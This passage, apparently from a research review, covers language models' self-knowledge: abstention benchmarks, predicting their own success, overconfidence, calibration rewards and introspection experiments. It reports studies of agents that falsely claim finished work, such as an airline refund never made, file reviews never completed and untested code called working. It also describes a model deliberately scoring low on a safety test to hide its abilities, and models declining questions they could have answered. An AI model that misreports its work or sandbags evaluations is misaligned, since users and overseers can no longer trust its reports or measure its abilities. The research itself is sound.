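The calculation gives equal weight to the unanswerable questions and the questions the model failed. A model that called every question faulty would therefore have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% on faulty questions. Its F1 would be 66.7 on faulty questions and zero on its own limits. Choosing between the two reports by coin toss would give an F1 of 50 on both. The table shows results for some of the models.

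| Model | Built-in reasoning | Knowledge: faulty question | Knowledge: own limit | Maths: faulty question | Maths: own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Off | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 74.0 | 55.2 | 76.8 | 52.2 |
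| Qwen3-32B | On | 73.1 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues describe the models' performance on faulty questions as reasonable, but on knowledge questions the best score, 78.2, is only about 12 points above what a model would get by calling every question faulty. The models' scores for recognising their own limits vary much more. More accurate models did not always score better on this measure. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most knowledge questions correctly (32.3%) but was poor at recognising when it could not answer correctly.

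Ren and colleagues also found that reasoning often made models worse at identifying the source of their uncertainty. In mathematics, the score for recognising their own limits fell with reasoning in all five pairs of Qwen3 models, and in the largest it fell to zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that training to solve hard problems makes a model more likely to assume that a solution exists. But on knowledge questions the same score rose in three of the five pairs, and GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, had the best score of all in mathematics.

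A low score can also occur because the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, or because it declined and gave a fault in the question as the reason. Ren and colleagues found cases where models wrongly attributed a failure to the question, and others where they wrongly attributed it to their own ability. In one problem, the task is to find how many pounds of chocolates Marissa and Ruiz make together. Marissa's rate is given as a fraction of Ruiz's, but Ruiz's rate is missing. Models often introduced symbols for the unknown amounts and reported that they were unable to work them out, instead of reporting that the problem was incomplete.

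In the reverse case, models were asked which phrase an editor removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. The answer is in the page's history, but models that did not know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. A user who believed them would try to reword a question that was already clear.

Models also sometimes decline questions they would have answered correctly. On knowledge questions, they got more answers right when the prompt required them to answer than when it allowed them to abstain.

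### Do models act on their doubts?

In AbstentionBench, reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This suggests that some failures to abstain occur after a model has detected that it can't answer the question.

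When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the chain of thought as abstentions, they identified more of the unanswerable questions but also flagged more of the answerable ones, especially with s1.1, whose developers had trained it to write "Wait" and reconsider. A second program that withheld the answer whenever it found such doubts would probably also withhold more answers to answerable questions.

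Barkan and colleagues found a much closer link between confidence and action. They asked each model to estimate its probability of succeeding at a programming task and offered it a contract with a reward for success and an equal penalty for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but these were too high. In a separate test, most of the models could also rank the tasks better than chance. The models' bad decisions in this experiment therefore came mainly from overconfidence rather than from ignoring their own estimates.

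The two sets of results are compatible because the instructions differed. Barkan and colleagues asked for a probability and penalised failure, whereas the standard AbstentionBench prompt did neither. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing the situations in which a model should not answer, abstention improved without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness, but it does show that models can abstain better than they usually do.

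HiL-Bench tests whether AI agents notice missing information and ask the user a suitable question about it, and a model can lose points on either. On Scale Labs' leaderboard in October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, with margins of error of four to five points. Astra is at or near the top of several of Scale Labs' other leaderboards, so being good at difficult tasks does not guarantee that a model will notice and fill gaps well.

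## Can models predict whether they will succeed at a task?

Assessing finished work is too late if a failed attempt can do damage. An agent that moves a company's database to a new system may lose data if it gets the job wrong, and one that works all night on a hopeless approach wastes money even if it breaks nothing. An agent that estimates its chance of success before the attempt can decline the job or pass it to a person, and one that does so during the attempt can stop.

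How high the estimate must be depends on the stakes. If success is worth R and failure costs L, an attempt pays on average only when the chance of success is above:

$$p^{*} = \frac{L}{R+L}$$

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, a model should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 50%. If a failure does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%, and a model that states a 95% chance when its real chance is 70% will take a task it should refuse.

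### Estimates before a short task

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues reported three experiments on how models estimate their own chances of success. The first used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

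Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently less overconfident or better at ranking tasks than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and also seemed to rank tasks better, although most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

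Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden chain of thought before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore do not show how well a reasoning model could predict its success by thinking about a task without solving it.

### What does overconfidence cost?

In the second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts, one at a time:

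1. The model read a programming task, stated its chance of success, and accepted or declined.
2. If it accepted, it wrote the program. It earned 1 dollar if the program passed every test and lost 1 dollar if it failed any.
3. It learned the result and its total profit, and all of this stayed in view for the next contract.

The tasks were of two types: those that all the tested models could solve and those that none could. A series of nine tasks can arrange the two types in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and each model worked through all 512. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would make 50 cents per contract.

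A model with probability p of success makes p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average by accepting. If it estimates its chance at 80% when the true chance is 40%, the estimate implies an expected gain of 60 cents, but the model loses 20 cents on average. Accepting is the right decision given the estimate, so better decision-making would not help unless the estimate also improved.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. But every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though it could do only half of the tasks.

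Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it accepted fewer contracts, not because it got better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, and that each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1. A model that accepts 90 contracts, 48 of them solvable, makes 48 − 42 = 6 dollars. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, and 33 of them are solvable, it makes 33 − 17 = 16 dollars with the same ranking. The instructions also helped by telling the models to treat any failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

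Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions were rational given their confidence estimates. At each level of profit so far, they looked for a confidence threshold that separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. All the models were risk-averse. For example, a model that accepts contracts only when its confidence is above 70% weighs a lost dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as a gained one. This caution partly made up for the inflated estimates.

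The evidence that the models were rational is limited. Barkan and colleagues also calculated how much each model valued money and found that every model preferred more to less, but their method gives that result for any threshold between 0 and 100%. It is more informative that the models kept to their thresholds, though this may have been easy because each model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision, in the same reply.

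The experiment also cannot distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of which tasks are hard for every model, because each task was solvable either by all the models or by none.

Overconfidence can sometimes make a model less able to deceive people. Barkan and colleagues consider a model that aims for a mediocre score on a safety test to hide what it can do. Suppose it wants to score 50%, so it tries to answer half the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If it succeeds on only 60% of those it tries, it will score 30%, and the testers may become suspicious. A model with more accurate estimates of its own success rate could hide its abilities better.

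### Do estimates improve as the work goes on?

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task. The model estimated its chance of solving the task after every call and again after submitting its repair. Some models had reasoning switched on because the tasks seemed too long to finish in hidden reasoning.

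Barkan and colleagues found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. They had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after submission than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

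The Sonnet models' ranking improved early in the task and then deteriorated. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on the ones they failed. Suppose a model starts with about 70% confidence on every task. Partway through, it may be at 90% on the tasks it will solve and 75% on the ones it will fail, which is a useful difference. If its confidence on the tasks it will fail reaches 88% by the end, the difference has almost gone.

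Faults in the benchmark make these results harder to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If a model solved all 82 and the tests rejected every solution, its measured success rate would be about 16 percentage points too low, and its overconfidence would be overstated by the same amount. Part of the rise in the Sonnet models' confidence may also have been justified, if their repairs worked but failed the tests. The faults cannot explain the overconfidence in the first two experiments, which used other tasks.

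The newest models in the three experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested three later models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. One agent did each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work started, the second agent could read the code but not run it. Later, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. The table gives the average estimates and the actual success rates in per cent.

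| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 27 |

The early estimates were again far too high, but here confidence fell during the work, and Opus 4.5 ended up underconfident. The set-up may explain the difference from the Sonnet results. An observer may be quicker to doubt than the agent doing the work, and the prompt for these later estimates included a question about signs of confusion.

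The growing doubt was mostly useless for predicting failure, because confidence fell by similar amounts on successful and failed attempts. Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones. The average estimate at the 75% mark was 17%, so at least about two thirds of the estimates were below 50%. A rule to stop whenever confidence dropped below 50% would therefore have ended most attempts, including many that were going to succeed.

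The estimates made before the work separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64. These figures are imprecise because each model had only 100 tasks. Recognising a hard task may be easier than recognising an attempt that is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found this in a small model trained to make such predictions.

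### Forecasts for research mathematics

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved mathematics problems. They asked it for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks with web access, computing tools and several copies of itself in parallel.

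After removing conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, Khaitan and colleagues had 87 left. The model estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
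| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Solving nine open conjectures is impressive, but the model's estimates of its chances were much too high at every level. Under the terms of the contract experiment, they implied a profit of about $20 for the whole set, but the model would have lost $69. It was considerably better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.714.

A good ranking can be valuable when success is worth much more than failure costs. Suppose a solution is worth 10 dollars and a failed attempt costs 1, so that an attempt is profitable on average if its chance of success is above about 9%. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, which would make 40 − 13 = 27 dollars. It solved five of the other 70, which would lose 15 dollars. Someone who distrusted the percentages could therefore still make money by starting with the highest-rated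 problems.

That conclusion rests on only nine solutions, some of which used the same method. Choosing problems by the model's estimates also favours those where it was too optimistic, so its estimates for conjectures in general may be less inflated. But an agent that picks its own work would face the same bias.

Deciding whether to start a task also requires an idea of how long it will take, which models tend to overestimate. In early tests for *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes for rebuilding a piece of software but took 17.5. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes and took 85, but its forecast was close mainly because its usual guess of about an hour and a half happened to be near its average running time. When one task took it ten times as long as another, its forecast was typically only about 1.7 times as long. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6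 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 also mostly overestimated their running times in the main tests. General optimism therefore doesn't fully explain models' errors, since they can overestimate both their chance of success and the time they need.

### When agents report success on unfinished work

The person who delegated a task often sees only the agent's final report, and a report of success conveys no uncertainty. The agent's own record of its actions often contains evidence that contradicts a false report of success, so such a report is more than a bad forecast.

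*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations conducted by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36% of the failures but only 6% of all conversations. In one case, an airline's agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database showed neither.

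False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Independent checking may therefore discourage false reports, though other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files small enough to fit in their context. A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's record. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews. They admitted the gap in 152 of these, did not mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. The table shows five of the models, with 100 reviews each.

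| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

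These rates should not be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five kinds of review and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents gave to developers in real programming sessions. They found that 37% contained at least one claim about the work that was false or that the agent's records did not support. This category is broader than false claims of completion, but in a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success.

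In one of those cases, a developer's program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and, without checking that the code worked, reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every instruction for creating a table, because each one began with a comment.

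GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents. It reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but it had never run that version. The building agents' records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's admission that it has not finished is therefore probably more reliable than its claim that it has.

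## Why are models overconfident, and can training correct it?

An agent that reports untested code as working and a chatbot that invents a date both present a plausible guess as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer two explanations. Learning to predict text leads a model to write some false statements even if everything in its training data is true. Tests and later training then reward it for guessing instead of admitting that it does not know.

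### Why does true text produce false statements?

The argument starts from a link between writing statements and sorting them. A model that writes only true statements must give them more probability than false ones, so its probabilities could also sort true from false. It follows that where sorting is hard, the model will write errors. Let V be the valid statements and E the plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their numbers. The proof has three steps:

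1. Mix valid statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors. Use the model to sort them, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
2. Each error accepted by mistake has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors accepted therefore cannot exceed the chance that the model writes one of them.
3. If the model is calibrated, the share of valid statements it rejects equals the total probability it gives to everything below the cut-off. Valid statements are few compared with errors, so nearly all of that probability belongs to errors.

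Together these steps give:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, err_sort is its error rate at sorting, and δ is its miscalibration at the cut-off. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. This calibration concerns the probabilities the model assigns to whole statements, not the confidence percentages a chatbot gives in its answers.

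If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, no pattern distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The model can then sort right dates from wrong ones little better than chance, and the bound implies an error rate near 100% whenever the model supplies a date.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many such gaps to expect. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not mention that person's birthday. The next birthday the model has to give therefore has about a 20% chance of being absent from its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated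 Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved a version without questions or "I don't know" answers. A model may also remember a fact poorly after a single mention, but the proof does not depend on this.

Some errors have other causes. Over ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", not as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

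The proof also does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a list of correct answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer, would never state a falsehood. Pretraining does not produce such a program because it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

### Why does guessing pay?

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores 0, so guessing never scores lower than declining, however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of scoring, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

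Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, and state this in the instructions. Guessing then follows the same rule as attempting a risky task. A right answer earns R = 1 and a wrong one costs L = t/(1−t), so guessing beats declining only if p is above:

$$\frac{L}{R+L} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{1+t/(1-t)} = t$$

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, guessing earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70%, it loses 0.2, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

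The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary marking, the guesser scores 70 and the cautious model scores 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser's 30 errors reduce its score to 70 − 90 = −20, while the cautious model still scores 60.

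Kalai and colleagues want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They doubt that a few extra hallucination tests could outweigh dozens of leaderboards that reward guessing.

Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive more directly. If some attempts at a question succeed, training discourages an attempt that ends in "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer, because both get the same negative weight.

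### How much does this explain?

The grading argument explains guessing better than it explains exaggerated confidence. Under ordinary grading, a model earns the same score whether it states 30% or 95% confidence, so something else must push the figure up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests one possible cause, the reward models that score replies during training. If these give higher scores to confident, detailed replies than to accurate ones, the trained model will learn to write confident, detailed replies.

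The proof about pretraining has a similar gap, since it applies only to well-calibrated base models. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Much of the overconfidence that users see may therefore arise after pretraining.

A penalty also works only if the model has a reasonable estimate of p. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested took too many contracts despite the penalty for failure, because they overestimated their chances of success. Changing the marking would reward good estimates more, but would not by itself produce them. Kalai and colleagues support the new marking with theory and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not test it by training models under both schemes.

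They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and cannot handle a question that the model understood differently from the user. Web search reduces errors, but a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

### Do models contain a signal that an answer is wrong?

Training could correct overconfidence more easily if something inside a model already distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found part of such a signal. The models it studied have internal patterns of activity that indicate whether they can recall facts about a particular athlete, film or other named entity. When researchers strengthened or weakened these patterns, a model refused questions about people it knew, or invented facts about people it didn't know.

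Recognising a name and retrieving facts about it are therefore partly separate processes. A model may answer a question when it recognises the name but lacks the requested fact. That would explain some confidently invented answers, but the experiment produced this mismatch by interfering with the model, so it does not show how often the mismatch happens naturally.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal signals mostly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". It may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because both answers come from the same association between Obama and Chicago, which is frequent in the training text.

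Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences of this kind to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated", like the one about Obama. They called the other errors, which hardly depended on who the subject was, "unassociated". They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for Llama-3-8B.

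| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Only the unassociated errors were easy to detect. This is partly by definition, because the method classed errors as associated when they resembled right answers in one respect. But associated errors also resembled right answers on measures not used to sort them. A little information about truth may remain, given the 0.69 in the top row.

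These results also limit how much the rarity of facts can explain. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated and 14% associated. Associated errors are therefore mostly a problem with famous subjects, which the training text covers well. Even for those subjects, unassociated errors were more than twice as common, so a good detector for them would still catch most mistakes. The experiment tested two small models on completing short factual sentences, and did not test models that reason before answering.

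Training Llama-3-8B to refuse gave a similar result. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 right answers, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was no higher than its refusal rate for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

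### Can a model report on its own internal state?

A signal inside a model helps a user only if it affects what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report a change in their internal state that the experimenter has made. The procedure, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it reads "Tell me about bread". Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents bread.
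2. Tell the model that an experimenter may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the bread pattern to the model's activations while it reads the question and replies.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and names the right concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable network layer and injection strength, so their average across all settings would be lower. The models often missed weak injections, and strong ones made them produce nonsense. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model said it detected nothing but still mentioned that the ocean was calm.

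The controls make it unlikely that the model was guessing. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 in 100. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. The detection rate was still 18%. Base models' detection rate was no higher than their false alarm rate, so later training seems to matter.

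*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at the most favourable layer, but it did not name the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Nearly three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, which suggests that the model detected that something was unusual but not what it was.

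Their extra controls were less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even under better settings, 29% of the time it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections to itself more often than it made either of these claims, so it probably does detect some injections, even allowing for its tendency to say yes.

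Detection and naming also responded differently to changes in the experiment. Putting the concept's name in the conversation beforehand helped naming more than detection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen named the concept far less often, so much of its earlier success probably came from the injection pushing the word into its reply. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids that problem because its models never write while an injection is active. Detection is harder to explain in this way because, according to an argument summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a pattern for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

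The experiments therefore support the claim that models have a narrow and unreliable ability to notice unusual internal states. That ability may not help much with overconfidence. When a model wrongly says Obama was born in Chicago, its internal activity looks like ordinary recall, so there may be nothing unusual to notice.

### Can a reward make stated confidence accurate?

The most direct remedy is to reward a model for its confidence as well as its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

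$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, stating 95% confidence gives an average reward of about −0.14, while stating 40% gives 0.16. An ordinary correctness reward would average 0.4 in both cases.

A reward for calibration might lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. This formula gives no advantage to such answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states its confidence q as p, the average reward is p − p(1−p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore maximises its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability as its confidence. The logarithmic score, another common measure, lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would receive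 about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would receive zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little evidence. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with averages for six question sets that the model was not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

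| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row shows what a model would score by always stating 100% confidence. Its calibration error would equal its error rate, and its AUROC would be at chance. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the unfamiliar sets, the model's confidence ranked its answers almost as well as on HotpotQA, but the calibration error was still 21 points. The model always answers, so it avoids excessive refusal, but the user has to decide which percentages to trust.

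In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant trained first on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell significantly, possibly because the extra training made it lose earlier knowledge. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the same type of reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

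### Can a model teach itself its limits?

RLCR needs questions with known answers. Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to do without them in *KnowRL*. The model invents tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight more times. The reward is the share of those eight judgements that agree with the majority, so seven matching judgements give a reward of 0.875, whether the majority called the task feasible or infeasible.

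After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0%, up from 33.6%, on a test of whether its judgements of its own tasks were consistent. Kale and Dhami describe this rise of 9.4 percentage points as a 28% gain, which is the relative increase. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1. Qwen2.5-7B improved by similar amounts on both tests.

The improvement on SelfAware is the more convincing evidence, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a judgement is true. A model that wrongly judges a task feasible all eight times gets the full reward. During training, the models also began to write tasks that were too easy or too complicated, which made agreement easy, and Kale and Dhami had to filter these out. The drawbacks of the training are hard to judge from the results, because an F1 score combines missed refusals with unnecessary ones,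 and neither test measures whether the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before.

### Does better self-knowledge carry over to new subjects?

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, released in February, targeted discrimination instead of calibration. Their method, ESMA, repeats four steps:

1. Make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters.
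2. Ask each copy trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer to each.
3. Give one point for a right answer and one point if the "yes" or "no" matched the result.
4. Shift the original model towards the changes that scored best.

Both points are necessary. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, one model learned to reply "I don't know" to everything, which made its "no" always correct.

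They measured discrimination with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said "yes", and the false alarm rate is the same share for the questions it got wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero, however high its accuracy. A hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50% give a d′ of about 1. The table shows results on trivia for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

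| Size | d′ before | d′ after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 50.4% | 60.7% |

GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 without this training, so the small models caught up with much stronger ones on this measure. Accuracy fell slightly in the smallest model and rose in the others. However, when the trained 3B model was allowed to reply "I don't know", its accuracy was 40.9%, about ten points lower than when it had to answer. The untrained model lost only 0.3 points. Much of the difference probably comes from questions that the trained model could have answered but declined.

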